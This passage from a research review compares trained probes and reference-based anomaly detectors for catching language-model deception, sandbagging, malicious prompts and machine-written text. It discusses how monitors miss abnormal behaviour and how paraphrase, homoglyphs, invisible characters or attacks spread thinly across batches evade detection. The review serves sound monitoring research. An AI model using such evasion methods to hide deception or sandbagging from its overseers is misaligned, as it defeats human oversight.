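Detecting deception is harder because a false statement can be an honest mistake. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a logistic regression probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B answered either honestly or deceptively. They then tested it on three other kinds of deception:

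- Hiding insider trading in a report.
- Hiding insider trading when asked to confirm it.
- Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

The AUROC was 0.71 on the reports, 0.87 on the confirmations and 0.61 on sandbagging.

They then reduced the hidden states to their 100 principal components, the directions along which the original role-playing data varied most. Probes trained on each new dataset within these directions reached between 0.87 and 0.95, so the information was still present there.

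Next, they looked for a smaller set of components on which a probe trained only on role-playing would work on other datasets. They added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on labelled examples from the new dataset, but still trained the probe's weights only on role-playing data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and the probe's AUROC rose by 0.22 on the reports and 0.23 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe had weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full hidden state.

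This search can't serve as a detector for new data because it uses labels from that data. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried to choose components without those labels. For each component, a language model read the eight role-playing examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. A probe on the 19 components with the top rating reached 0.88 on the reports and 0.66 on sandbagging. This closed 78% of the gap to the best set the search had found on the reports, and 25% on sandbagging.

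The method resembles the credit modellers' practice of keeping only variables they have a reason to trust. Its results suggest that choosing cues for a reason can help a trained probe, whose weights are still learned from labels. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one language model and one source dataset, and the gain on sandbagging was small.

There may also be no single direction for deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model process the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained probes to tell the two cases apart. Across 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, the wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the layer and the choice of factual statements each explained less than 3%.

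The default instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.69 over ten deception datasets. The best single alternative, which Natarajan and colleagues chose on separate validation examples, reached 0.72. Picking the best instructions for each dataset from a list based on types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.80. They picked these after seeing the test results, so part of the gain comes from luck in choosing the best of many. Training probes on each dataset's own examples gave a much larger gain, with scores of at least 0.99 on nine of the ten datasets.

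### Changing what the probe reads

Other repairs still let training choose the direction but change the hidden state that the probe reads. David and Fomin, who work at the security company Zenity, added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of this suffix. The system then discards the suffix and generates its reply without it. David and Fomin trained probes with each dataset left out in turn and tested them on nine datasets with malicious prompts. The table shows the change in AUROC, in points, compared with no suffix.

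| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

The meaningless labels A and B worked nearly as well as the real ones on Llama and Gemma. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify improves the ranking, whatever the classes are called. Naming the real classes did help at a threshold set for 1% false alarms. The benefit of adding a suffix is modest and uneven. It was largest where the original probe was weak, for example from 81 to 91 points on HarmBench with Llama, and Qwen gained little because its probe was already close to the maximum. With Llama, a suffix with the instruction to read carefully lowered the AUROC on one dataset from 83 to 63 points.

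In everyday use, monitors also have to catch harmful passages that may be a small part of a long input. Suppose ten tokens of an attack each score 10 and every other token scores 0. The average is 5 in a 20-token prompt but only 0.1 in a 1,000-token prompt. The highest score is 10 in both, although a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score highly by chance. A last-token probe avoids averaging but depends on a single hidden state. In ProbeDrift, where the answers were fairly short, averaging over the answer's tokens and reading only the last one gave almost the same PRR when the training and test tasks were the same, 0.58 and 0.57. After training on a different task, they gave 0.25 and 0.09.

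The probes that Kramár and colleagues developed in 2026 to monitor Google's Gemini models combine information from many positions in more elaborate ways. One design learns how much weight to give each position, and another relies on the positions with the highest scores. David and Fomin built their own versions and compared them with and without a suffix. Adding a suffix improved the AUROC on left-out datasets in 110 of 120 combinations of model, layer, design and suffix. For the highest-score design, the average gain was 4.5 points on Gemma, 2.0 on Llama and 0.4 on Qwen.

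## Detectors that store examples of normal behaviour

A trained probe needs examples of what it has to detect, and none exist for an attack nobody has thought of yet. A detector with a known-normal reference instead stores ordinary inputs and flags whatever lies far from them. Researchers call this anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection. Such a detector counts as unlearned, but it may compute millions of numbers from the ordinary inputs, and these can go out of date as fitted weights can.

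### Distance from an average

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a hidden state h lies from the average μ of the normal examples, relative to how much normal examples vary in that direction. Its square is

(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal examples. Squaring doesn't change the ranking, so the square can serve as the score.

Suppose that hidden states have only two positions, with average μ = (5, 3). Each position has variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so they tend to be high together or low together. If an input differs from the average by (a, b), the formula gives

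(a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

A request at (7, 5) differs from the average by (2, 2) and scores 4.4. A request at (7, 1) differs by (2, −2) and scores 40. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second breaks the pattern of normal requests. If normal requests follow a Gaussian distribution, 1% of them score above 9.21. A threshold at that score flags only the request at (7, 1) of these two.

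A single average works badly when normal inputs form separate clusters. For example, if the stored examples are at (−3, 0), (−3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1), their average is (0, 0). A new input at (0, 0) then gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible, although no stored example is near it. Nearest-neighbour distance instead measures how far the input is from the closest stored example. Here that distance is 3, while each stored example is only 1 away from its own nearest neighbour. The local outlier factor refines this method by comparing how densely stored examples surround the input with how densely they surround its neighbours. Both methods must keep the examples and search them for every new input.

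### Testing a whole batch

A two-sample test checks whether a batch of inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the reference. A crude version sets a threshold that 1% of normal inputs exceed, then counts how many inputs in the batch exceed it. In a batch of 10,000 normal requests, the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. If 50 of the requests are attacks that exceed the threshold, the count rises to about 150. That is five standard deviations above the expected count, which is convincing evidence of a shift even though no single alarm is. In a batch of a million requests, the standard deviation is about 100, so the same 50 attacks would raise the count by only half a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from chance.

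More sophisticated tests compare whole distributions instead of one count. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies such a test to a language model's hidden states, with only attack-free traffic as the reference. On a collection of jailbreaks, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of a normal-only detector on language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a particular mistaken rule when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, the mistaken rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The answers to Bob prompts stand in for bad behaviour that a developer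 has not anticipated. The team trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

The detector's reference contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter. At every layer, a probe estimated whether the statement was true, and the detector collected these estimates in a list. It computed the mean and covariance of the reference lists and used Mahalanobis distance as its score. The probes could use labels, but the labels recorded whether statements were true, not whether Bob was answering.

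The detector had to distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest questions, so even the normal test examples differed from the reference. With the two best kinds of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 over 11 datasets. It was nearly perfect on most datasets and lower on three where the model behaved similarly whether the name was Alice or Bob.

This is good evidence that a stored reference can still rank inputs well after a shift from easy to hard questions. As Mallen and colleagues acknowledge, good ranking does not guarantee a good threshold. Suppose that Alice's easy questions all score below 9, her hard ones score about 20 and Bob's hard ones about 40. The AUROC on the hard questions is then close to 1, but a threshold set on the easy questions flags every hard question that Alice answers correctly.

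### Changing the names

The detector could have done well just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. In a follow-up, EleutherAI, the research group that ran the original experiment, replaced the two names with two sets of names. The reference used four of the names that called for correct answers, and the test used twelve others. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's hidden states now averaged 0.87.

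Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, reported 0.82 for the same method on Mistral and 0.74 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The local outlier factor did slightly better, at 0.85 and 0.76. The table shows AUROC by subject, averaged over the detectors they tried.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five datasets) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
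| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Three of the low figures for Llama are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama never learned to behave differently on the hemispheres, implication or science tasks. It did learn to do so on populations and sentiment, but the average detector still did no better than chance on those tasks. Detector performance was predicted well by the gap between the average hidden states under the two sets of names, relative to the states' overall spread, and this gap was smaller in Llama. EleutherAI called the results discouraging, because a model could apparently develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods would miss, and made the work a lower priority.

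A harmless shift in the right answers may explain the poor result on science. The right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so correct answers to hard questions may have looked abnormal too. However, the population questions had an equally extreme reversal, and the detectors on Mistral still worked on them.

Johnston and colleagues also tested a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. It scored 0.64 on Mistral, while detectors using Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor scored 0.82 to 0.85. This result favours the unlearned detectors, but they had stored easier questions from the same datasets as the test, while the probe was trained on a separate set of statements. A fairer comparison would have used a probe trained on both kinds of answer with some of the names and tested on the other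 names.

### Larger pretrained models

Detectors of this kind improve when the underlying model improves. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted a single average and covariance to the hidden states of unmodified models without using labels. They added a small constant to each variance so that the covariance matrix was always invertible. The table gives the AUROC for three sizes of the image model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3.

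| Normal inputs | Abnormal inputs | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of 200 kinds of object | Similar photographs of other things | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Requests that an assistant supports | Requests that it doesn't support | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | Text from other sources | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

On film reviews, the much older language model BERT had already reached 0.97, so larger models did not help on every task. Barkley and colleagues also built a more elaborate detector by training a small neural network on the normal hidden states. With the largest models, it did about as well as Mahalanobis distance.

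These tests count every input from another source as something to detect, even a harmless one such as a request that an assistant doesn't support. A higher AUROC on them therefore means that the detector is more sensitive to change in general, which could cause more false alarms when ordinary users change what they ask.

### The best distance depends on the training

How the underlying model is trained also matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detection scores on 56 image classifiers that shared an architecture and a set of training images but differed in how they were trained. No score was best in every case. The particular pairing of score and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

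Several scores that rely on particular patterns of activation did best on the standard training method, which is probably the one their designers used. Nearest-neighbour distance and other scores based on distances or general statistics were usually more stable, which modestly supports using simple references when the underlying model changes. But none of the 21 scores came from a classifier trained to recognise the abnormal class, so the study can't show whether reference detectors are more robust than trained probes.

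Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best family of scores also changes with the severity of the shift. How well Mahalanobis distance works depends on how the developer prepares the features. Normalising them first gave better results in 93% of comparisons on one network and 61% on another.

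They then tried to predict which scores would work for a new model using only its hidden states on normal training data. The predictions worked between two related types of network, but on a larger collection of image models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as the predicted one. A developer may therefore need some abnormal examples to choose a distance, even though calculating it requires none.

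### A hospital joins the service

The earlier two-position detector, with its average at (5, 3) and its threshold at 9.21, checks a million harmless requests a day and flags 1% of them, or 10,000. Then a hospital starts using the service and sends 45,000 of the million requests. Its requests vary as much as everyone else's but centre on (9, 7). About 91% of them score above the threshold, which raises the daily total to about 50,000 false alarms, or 5% of requests. If each alarm takes a minute to check, the work grows from 21 eight-hour shifts a day to 104.

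The operator can bring false alarms back to 1% by raising the threshold to about 26, but some attacks then get through. A linear probe with w = (1, −1), trained on known attacks that centre on (7, 1), keeps the same scores and false alarms because the hospital raises both positions equally. The table gives each detector's TPR at an FPR of 1%, assuming attacks have the same spread as normal requests.

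| | Mahalanobis distance | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack at (7, 1), before the hospital joins | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Known attack at (7, 1), afterwards | 91% | nearly 100% |
| New attack at (9, 7), before | 91% | 1% |
| New attack at (9, 7), afterwards | 22% | 1% |

The normal-only detector loses more than the probe in both cases, contrary to the common claim, but it still catches the new attack much better. It catches that attack only because it reacts to anything unfamiliar, and the hospital is unfamiliar too. A different harmless change, along the probe's own direction, would also raise the probe's false alarms. Mahalanobis distance is exposed to more such changes because it responds to every direction.

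Harmless changes in the input matter less if they barely affect its representation. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector only to safe prompts and tested it on 18 benchmarks of harmful and harmless text. Its false positive rate was up to 40 times lower than those of specialised safety models, and a version fitted only to safe English text worked in more than 14 languages. A detector fitted only to normal examples therefore doesn't have to raise more false alarms than one trained on both classes. Presumably, safe text in other languages has representations close to those of safe English text. The detector would miss any attack whose representation is also close to them.

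### Refreshing the reference

The obvious way to reduce the hospital's false alarms is to add its requests to the reference. This takes less work than retraining a probe on both classes because it requires no examples of attacks. But somebody has to confirm that the new requests are harmless, and the detector raises another 40,000 false alarms each day until they are added. Without that check, an attacker could send slightly unusual requests for weeks until they became part of the reference.

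How the operator refreshes the reference also matters. Recomputing a single average and covariance from all the traffic helps little, because the hospital sends only 4.5% of it. With the old threshold, more than half of the hospital's requests would still set off the alarm. If the operator instead stores a separate average for the hospital and scores each request by its distance from the nearer average, false alarms return to about 1% and detection of the known attack to nearly 100%. But the new attack at (9, 7) lies in the same place as the hospital's requests, which the detector now classifies as normal, so the attack almost always gets through.

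Some operators might also store malicious examples and flag only requests that are closer to those than to the normal ones. The detector would then not flag the hospital's requests, but it would also miss any new attack that resembles the stored attacks no more than the hospital's requests do.

### What batches cost

Judging batches helped in the experiments with two sets of names. A method that also used unlabelled statistics from the test data averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. But abnormal answers were common in that test data, whereas real attacks are often a tiny share of traffic.

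Testing requests in batches doesn't solve the problem of harmless change either. After the hospital joins, a typical batch of 10,000 requests has about 500 above the original threshold instead of 100, an excess of forty standard deviations. The test correctly detects that the traffic has changed, but someone still has to find out whether the change is harmful. The operator must also wait for a batch to fill, and the service may answer the first attacks before then.

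An adaptive adversary could spread attacks thinly across batches, or word them so that their hidden states stay close to normal. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that standard methods fairly easily detected images altered to fool a classifier, but the group did not test whether an attacker could also fool the detectors.

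## Detecting machine-written text across domains, generators and rewriting

Teachers, editors and website moderators often want to know whether a language model wrote a text. Some detectors apply a fixed formula to the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text's tokens, while others are classifiers trained on texts labelled as human or machine. Researchers often run both on the same texts, so there are many direct comparisons between unlearned and trained detectors.

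### Two formulas and a classifier

Machine-written text tends to contain more tokens that language models rate as likely than human text does. The average log probability of a text's tokens is therefore a simple detection score, and a high value suggests that a machine wrote the text. But an unusual subject lowers this average for both human and machine text. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars correct for this by comparing the tokens' log probabilities with the values expected from a model's predictions at the same positions.

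Let p_i(v) be the probability that a model gives to token v at position i, given the text before it, and let x_i be the token that is actually there. If v is drawn at random from p_i, then log p_i(v) has some mean m_i and variance s_i². With a single model, Fast-DetectGPT's score is

D = Σ (log p_i(x_i) − m_i) / √(Σ s_i²),

where both sums run over all positions. It measures how many standard deviations the text's log probability lies above the expected value, and a high score suggests a machine.

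Binoculars adds a second model, with probabilities q_i(v), and takes a ratio:

B = Σ log p_i(x_i) / Σ (Σ_v p_i(v) log q_i(v)).

The score is a ratio. The numerator measures how surprising the text is to one model, and the denominator measures how surprising that model's own predictions would be to a second model. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

In an invented 20-token example, the first model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and two other words 0.1 each at every position, so a text sampled from it would contain four unlikely words on average. D is 1.12 for a text with only two unlikely words and −1.12 for a text with six. If the second model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, B is 0.59 for the first text and 1.16 for the second, and the usual Binoculars threshold of 0.901 flags only the first. Replacing four likely words in that text with unlikely synonyms is enough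 to keep it from being flagged.

A fine-tuned classifier scores a hidden state much as a linear probe does, with no such formula, but training also adjusts all the weights of the underlying language model. The smaller version of RoBERTa, a common choice, has 125 million weights. The classifier can use any feature that separates the two classes, including some unrelated to token probabilities.

### Text that people and models write together

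The largest recent comparison uses Chinese text. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *C-HAT-Bench*, started with 5,000 human-written texts from five domains and had six language models produce about 240,000 variants. In the reference setting, a model sees the first 30 tokens of a human text and writes the rest. There are also ten collaborative settings:

- In four of them, a model fills gaps in a human text. The gaps cover either 15–35% or 50–75% of the characters, in one block or several.
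- In two, a model rewrites the whole text, either lightly or deeply.
- In four, a model writes from a prompt. The least detailed prompt gives only a topic and a length, and the most detailed adds an outline and a sample text.

Yang and colleagues ran ten unlearned and seven trained detectors without further training. The table shows the AUROC for eight of them, both in the reference setting and averaged over the ten collaborative settings.

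| Detector | Reference | Average of ten | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability (unlearned) | 0.743 | 0.683 | 0.060 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (unlearned) | 0.725 | 0.621 | 0.104 |
| Binoculars (unlearned) | 0.874 | 0.710 | 0.164 |
| SpecDetect (unlearned) | 0.895 | 0.821 | 0.074 |
| ChatGPT Detector (trained) | 0.724 | 0.671 | 0.053 |
| ReMoDetect (trained) | 0.833 | 0.782 | 0.051 |
| BLOOMZ-3B (trained) | 0.979 | 0.777 | 0.202 |
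| Longformer (trained) | 0.826 | 0.609 | 0.217 |

SpecDetect, which measures how strongly the log probabilities fluctuate from token to token, has the highest average score in the collaborative settings. The trained BLOOMZ-3B drops more than Binoculars but still scores higher. The trained ReMoDetect drops the least of the eight detectors.

Across all 17 detectors, AUROC fell by an average of 0.084 for the unlearned ones and 0.093 for the trained ones. These averages include four detectors that did not work properly even in the reference setting. Three were trained classifiers close to chance. The fourth was an unlearned score based on entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.317 because it ranked texts the wrong way round. Its AUROC rose to 0.352 in the collaborative settings, which counts as an improvement in the average even though it separated the classes less well. Without these four, the nine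 remaining unlearned detectors fell from 0.808 to 0.711 and the four remaining trained ones from 0.841 to 0.710. The trained classifiers lost more because they started higher, and both groups ended at almost the same AUROC.

ReMoDetect scored 0.800 on deeply rewritten text, slightly below its reference score, probably because its training data included text that a machine had partly rewritten. BLOOMZ-3B scored 0.634 on the same text, but 0.998 on text that models wrote from only a topic and a length. Yang and colleagues conclude that the deciding factor is whether a detector's evidence, learned or built in, stays aligned with the way people and models produced the text, rather than whether the detector was supervised.

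A change of domain also affected unlearned and trained detectors about equally. The gap between a detector's best and worst domain averaged 0.22 for the unlearned detectors and 0.23 for the trained ones. Most detectors did best on legal documents, perhaps because constrained legal wording leaves people less room to write unpredictably.

Detectors do worse in the collaborative settings partly because averaging over the whole text dilutes the evidence when a model writes only 15–35% of it. This would happen even if the detector's cues were still current. When the machine-written passage was a single block at the end, the most accurate of the 17 detectors, SpecDetect, reached 56.4% accuracy at an FPR of 1%, where guessing would give 50%. At that accuracy, it catches about one in seven of the texts that contain machine writing.

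### Classifiers away from home

Detectors trained on one benchmark often fail badly on another. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on four benchmarks and tested each version on all four. IntelLabs contains peer reviews, FAID contains academic writing, and MAGE and MIRAGE mix several genres. The table shows the AUROC.

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
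|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.785 | 0.752 |
| MAGE | 0.931 | 0.982 | 0.718 | 0.787 |
| FAID | 0.949 | 0.551 | 0.997 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 | 0.605 | 0.920 | 0.976 |

The classifiers' average AUROC is 0.99 on the benchmark each was trained on and 0.78 on the others. At an FPR of 1%, their average TPR drops from 88% to 31%. TPR can be low even when AUROC is high. The classifier trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4% of FAID's machine-written texts at that FPR.

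Shen and colleagues traced much of the problem to errors on human texts. When they trained a classifier on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested it on the tenth, it labelled many human-written texts as machine-written with near certainty. Pooling several benchmarks for training helped but did not eliminate the problem. This supports the claim that training picks up cues that fail under distribution shift, but the study didn't test an unlearned detector, so we can't tell whether one would have done better.

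*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) reports on classifiers trained on HC3 Plus, which pairs human answers with ChatGPT's and also includes translations, summaries and paraphrases. The researchers set each detector's threshold on HC3 Plus validation data and kept it fixed when testing on M4, a collection of English texts from five domains and eight families of generators. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of machine texts and human texts that a detector labels correctly.

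| Detector | Balanced accuracy on M4 |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa with 30 added language features (trained) | 84.5% |
| BERT (trained) | 79.6% |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 77.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (unlearned) | 77.3% |
| Log-rank (unlearned) | 73.2% |
| RADAR (trained earlier, on other data) | 67.8% |

DeBERTa, a trained classifier, had the best result, but the ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers barely beat Fast-DetectGPT. DeBERTa's lead may be somewhat inflated. It had been adjusted specifically to perform better on new data, and it averaged 83.2% over five training runs.

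Two classifiers trained on the same data can fail on different kinds of text. BERT was 87% accurate on M4's Wikipedia texts and 69% on its arXiv papers, while RoBERTa was 69% accurate on Wikipedia and 92% on arXiv. Both scored above 98% on the ordinary test questions in HC3 Plus, so a developer with labels from that dataset alone could not have predicted this difference. The DeBERTa version, with the same threshold, wrongly flagged 44% of human texts in another large collection.

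### What RAID scores leave out

RAID, a benchmark that Dugan and colleagues released in 2024, tests detectors on more than six million texts from 11 language models. It includes twelve kinds of deliberate alteration, such as paraphrase, invisible characters and homoglyphs (letters from other alphabets that look like ordinary ones). Its organisers keep the test labels secret, but anyone can train on the public part, which contains the same kinds of alteration.

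Trained classifiers do extremely well on RAID. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on RAID and several other collections, and it caught 99.0% of RAID's hidden machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%. They also tested every rival on RAID's public leaderboard with a released model. ADAL caught 96% on RAID, but its balanced accuracy averaged only 55% on three other tests. MELD caught 99.8% on RAID and averaged 86% on those tests. Mady and colleagues' own classifier averaged 93%, but it had an advantage over most rivals because it had trained on data from the same sources as the three tests.

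Training more heavily on one benchmark can make a classifier worse on another. When Mady and colleagues trained a classifier on about six times as many RAID examples, its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 0.55 points on RAID but fell by 3.4 points on MAGE.

Several commercial detectors score above 99% on RAID. Their makers have not released the models, so the comparison on other collections excludes them. Their RAID scores are weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar writing, since a high RAID score revealed little about ADAL.

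Mady and colleagues also found a weakness that has little to do with fitted weights. They trained a classifier on text cleaned of invisible characters and homoglyphs, then tested it at an FPR of 1% on RAID data that had not been cleaned. It caught 11% of machine texts with homoglyphs and 1% of those with invisible characters. Cleaning each test text before scoring raised both figures to 97%, the same as for unaltered texts. Fast-DetectGPT also did poorly on the altered texts and recovered after cleaning. As in Shill and Nandi's tests with invisible characters, the alterations disrupt both trained and unlearned detectors. The cleaning applies a fixed list of substitutions, much like stripping the punctuation from "v.ia.g.ra".

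### A formula can suit the models it was tested on

Unlearned scores also reflect the generators their designers had available. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that stock phrases such as "we propose an efficient framework" look likely whether a person or a machine writes them, so they built Uncertainty++, a score that focuses on the least likely tokens in each text. Of the several cut-offs they tried on Reddit posts, the bottom 15% worked best.

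On those posts, this restriction raised the average AUROC over 12 generators, most of them fairly small open models, from 0.889 to 0.956. Although the restriction changed no weights, it lowered the AUROC from 0.953 to 0.889 for GPT-4 Turbo, the only proprietary model among the generators and the one that differed most from the rest.

The score still transferred well to some newer models. On arXiv papers, its AUROC was 0.941 for text from GPT-5 and 0.928 for text from Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.817 and 0.914 for Fast-DetectGPT. On financial questions, however, its AUROC for GPT-5 text was 0.774, compared with 0.744 for a plain average log probability.

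### Paraphrase

Paraphrasing replaces the words whose probabilities these formulas measure, so it should make them less accurate even when another language model does the rewording. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write texts in the style of arXiv papers and then had either GPT-5 or the much smaller Phi-2 paraphrase them. They left the human texts unchanged, so the test is one-sided. The table shows the AUROC for four of the seven methods.

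| Detector | Original | Paraphrased by GPT-5 | Paraphrased by Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.730 | 0.623 | 0.486 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.817 | 0.645 | 0.721 |
| Lastde | 0.888 | 0.772 | 0.858 |
| Uncertainty++ | 0.941 | 0.776 | 0.857 |

Paraphrasing by GPT-5 lowered the performance of all seven unlearned methods by more than 10 points, so detectors without fitted weights can also be vulnerable to rewording. The effect depends on the paraphraser. Shill and Nandi found that an automatic paraphraser raised Binoculars' AUROC, presumably because it replaced the original words with more predictable ones.

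Paraphrasing also weakens trained classifiers substantially. In Shen and colleagues' tests on MAGE, paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 lowered the AUROC of a fine-tuned RoBERTa from 0.982 to 0.782, and that of a Longformer classifier from 0.990 to 0.750. These drops are larger than most in Guo and colleagues' study, but the texts and paraphrasers differ, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of detector is more robust.

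Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, compared unlearned and trained detectors on the same paraphrases. They collected about 16,000 human-written sentences, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write machine versions, and had language models paraphrase those versions up to three times. They list RADAR as a zero-shot detector, but it is a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model that was itself being trained to evade it.

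| Detector | Human against machine text | Human against machine text paraphrased three times |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (unlearned) | 0.579 | 0.428 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (unlearned) | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| RADAR (trained) | 0.793 | 0.797 |

Here the trained classifier, RADAR, outperforms the two unlearned detectors before and after paraphrase, and its performance does not drop. The unlearned detectors were weak even before paraphrase, probably because a single sentence gives them few tokens to average over. RADAR is also far from reliable, since it caught only 6% of the paraphrased sentences at a 1% false positive rate.

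RADAR's training prepared it for paraphrase but not for other changes. Its AUROC was 0.540 in the reference setting of C-HAT-Bench, and it ranked last of the six detectors on M4. A trained classifier can therefore withstand a change its developers anticipated but still fail on others.

Zha and colleagues also tested whether detectors could tell human sentences from machine sentences after a model had paraphrased both once. RADAR's AUROC dropped to 0.633 and Fast-DetectGPT's to 0.504. This is partly a problem of definition, because a language model chose the final wording in both classes. A detector that flags all the sentences may be right that a model worded them, even though the ideas in some came from people.

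### Stored examples of a machine's style

A detector could instead store examples of machine writing and look for texts in a similar style. It needs a representation that captures style and ignores meaning. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, built one in these steps:

1. Take about a million Reddit posts by people and have a language model paraphrase each one.
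2. Give another model the paraphrase, an embedding of the original post's meaning and an embedding of its style.
3. Train that model to reconstruct the original post, adjusting the style embedding but keeping the meaning embedding fixed.

A paraphrase keeps a text's meaning but changes its style, so the style embedding learns to represent the stylistic features that the paraphrase removed. To detect text from a particular generator, the detector averages the style embeddings of a few stored examples of its text. The score is the cosine similarity between this average, called a prototype, and the new text's embedding.

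This scoring rule is not fitted to labels, so the detector is close to unlearned. But its embedding was trained, also without labels, on pairs of human text and machine paraphrases, which are unusually relevant to detecting machine-written text.

The scores here are areas under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, scaled so that a useless detector gets about 50 and a perfect one 100. On M4, Binoculars scored 69, Fast-DetectGPT 65 and the trained ReMoDetect 64. A detector using a single stored example also scored 69, and with five examples it scored 96. The stored examples came from the same generator and domain as the texts to be caught, information the other detectors lacked.

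The choice of embedding mattered more than storing examples. With a standard semantic embedding instead of the style embedding, the same rule and number of examples reached only 62.

Rivera Soto and colleagues then paraphrased some test texts with DIPPER, a model designed to evade detectors. Performance fell as the share of paraphrased texts grew, but it stayed above 90 if the detector also stored examples of DIPPER's paraphrases, even when most test texts were paraphrases. This resembles RADAR's success, since both detectors were prepared for rewording. Because the stored and tested paraphrases came from the same model, the result doesn't show how well the detector would handle paraphrases from a different one.

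With plenty of labelled data, training still has an advantage on familiar text. A nearest-neighbour detector that used the style embedding and MAGE's 319,000 training texts scored 73 on MAGE's test set, while a Longformer classifier trained on the same texts scored 81. Rivera Soto and colleagues also fine-tuned the style embedding on these labels to pull machine texts towards a fixed centre, which makes this version a trained classifier even though its score is a distance. On text from unseen generators, its full AUROC was 0.97 and the Longformer's was 0.93, but on unseen domains the Longformer scored 0.95 and the fine-tuned embedding 0.91.

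A few examples from the new domain can also help a trained classifier. FAID's detector, which combines a trained classifier with a database of examples, classified texts from an unseen domain as human, machine or mixed with 62.8% accuracy. Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa reached 72.7% without seeing that domain, and 91.5% after further training on examples from it. They regard this extra training as the fair counterpart to FAID's database. The ease of adding examples to a database is therefore not in itself a reason to expect better results than retraining would give.

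### Matching a text against everything a model has written

The most literal reference detector for machine writing stores the machine's outputs. Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023 in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, which also introduced DIPPER. A company that runs a chatbot keeps every reply. When somebody submits a suspicious text, the company searches for the stored reply closest to it in meaning and flags the text if the two are similar enough. Rewording changes token probabilities, but it should largely preserve the meaning and therefore the match.

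Measurements in *PADBen* support that reasoning. Zha and colleagues used embeddings to compare the meaning of human texts with that of versions a language model had paraphrased repeatedly. The average cosine distance from the original grew from 0.085 after two rounds to 0.134 after ten. In a separate comparison, human texts were 0.195 from texts that GPT-4o wrote to express the same meaning. Even ten rounds of paraphrase therefore left a text fairly close to its source. This evidence is indirect because Zha and colleagues did not search a large store, where one of many unrelated texts could be the closest match.

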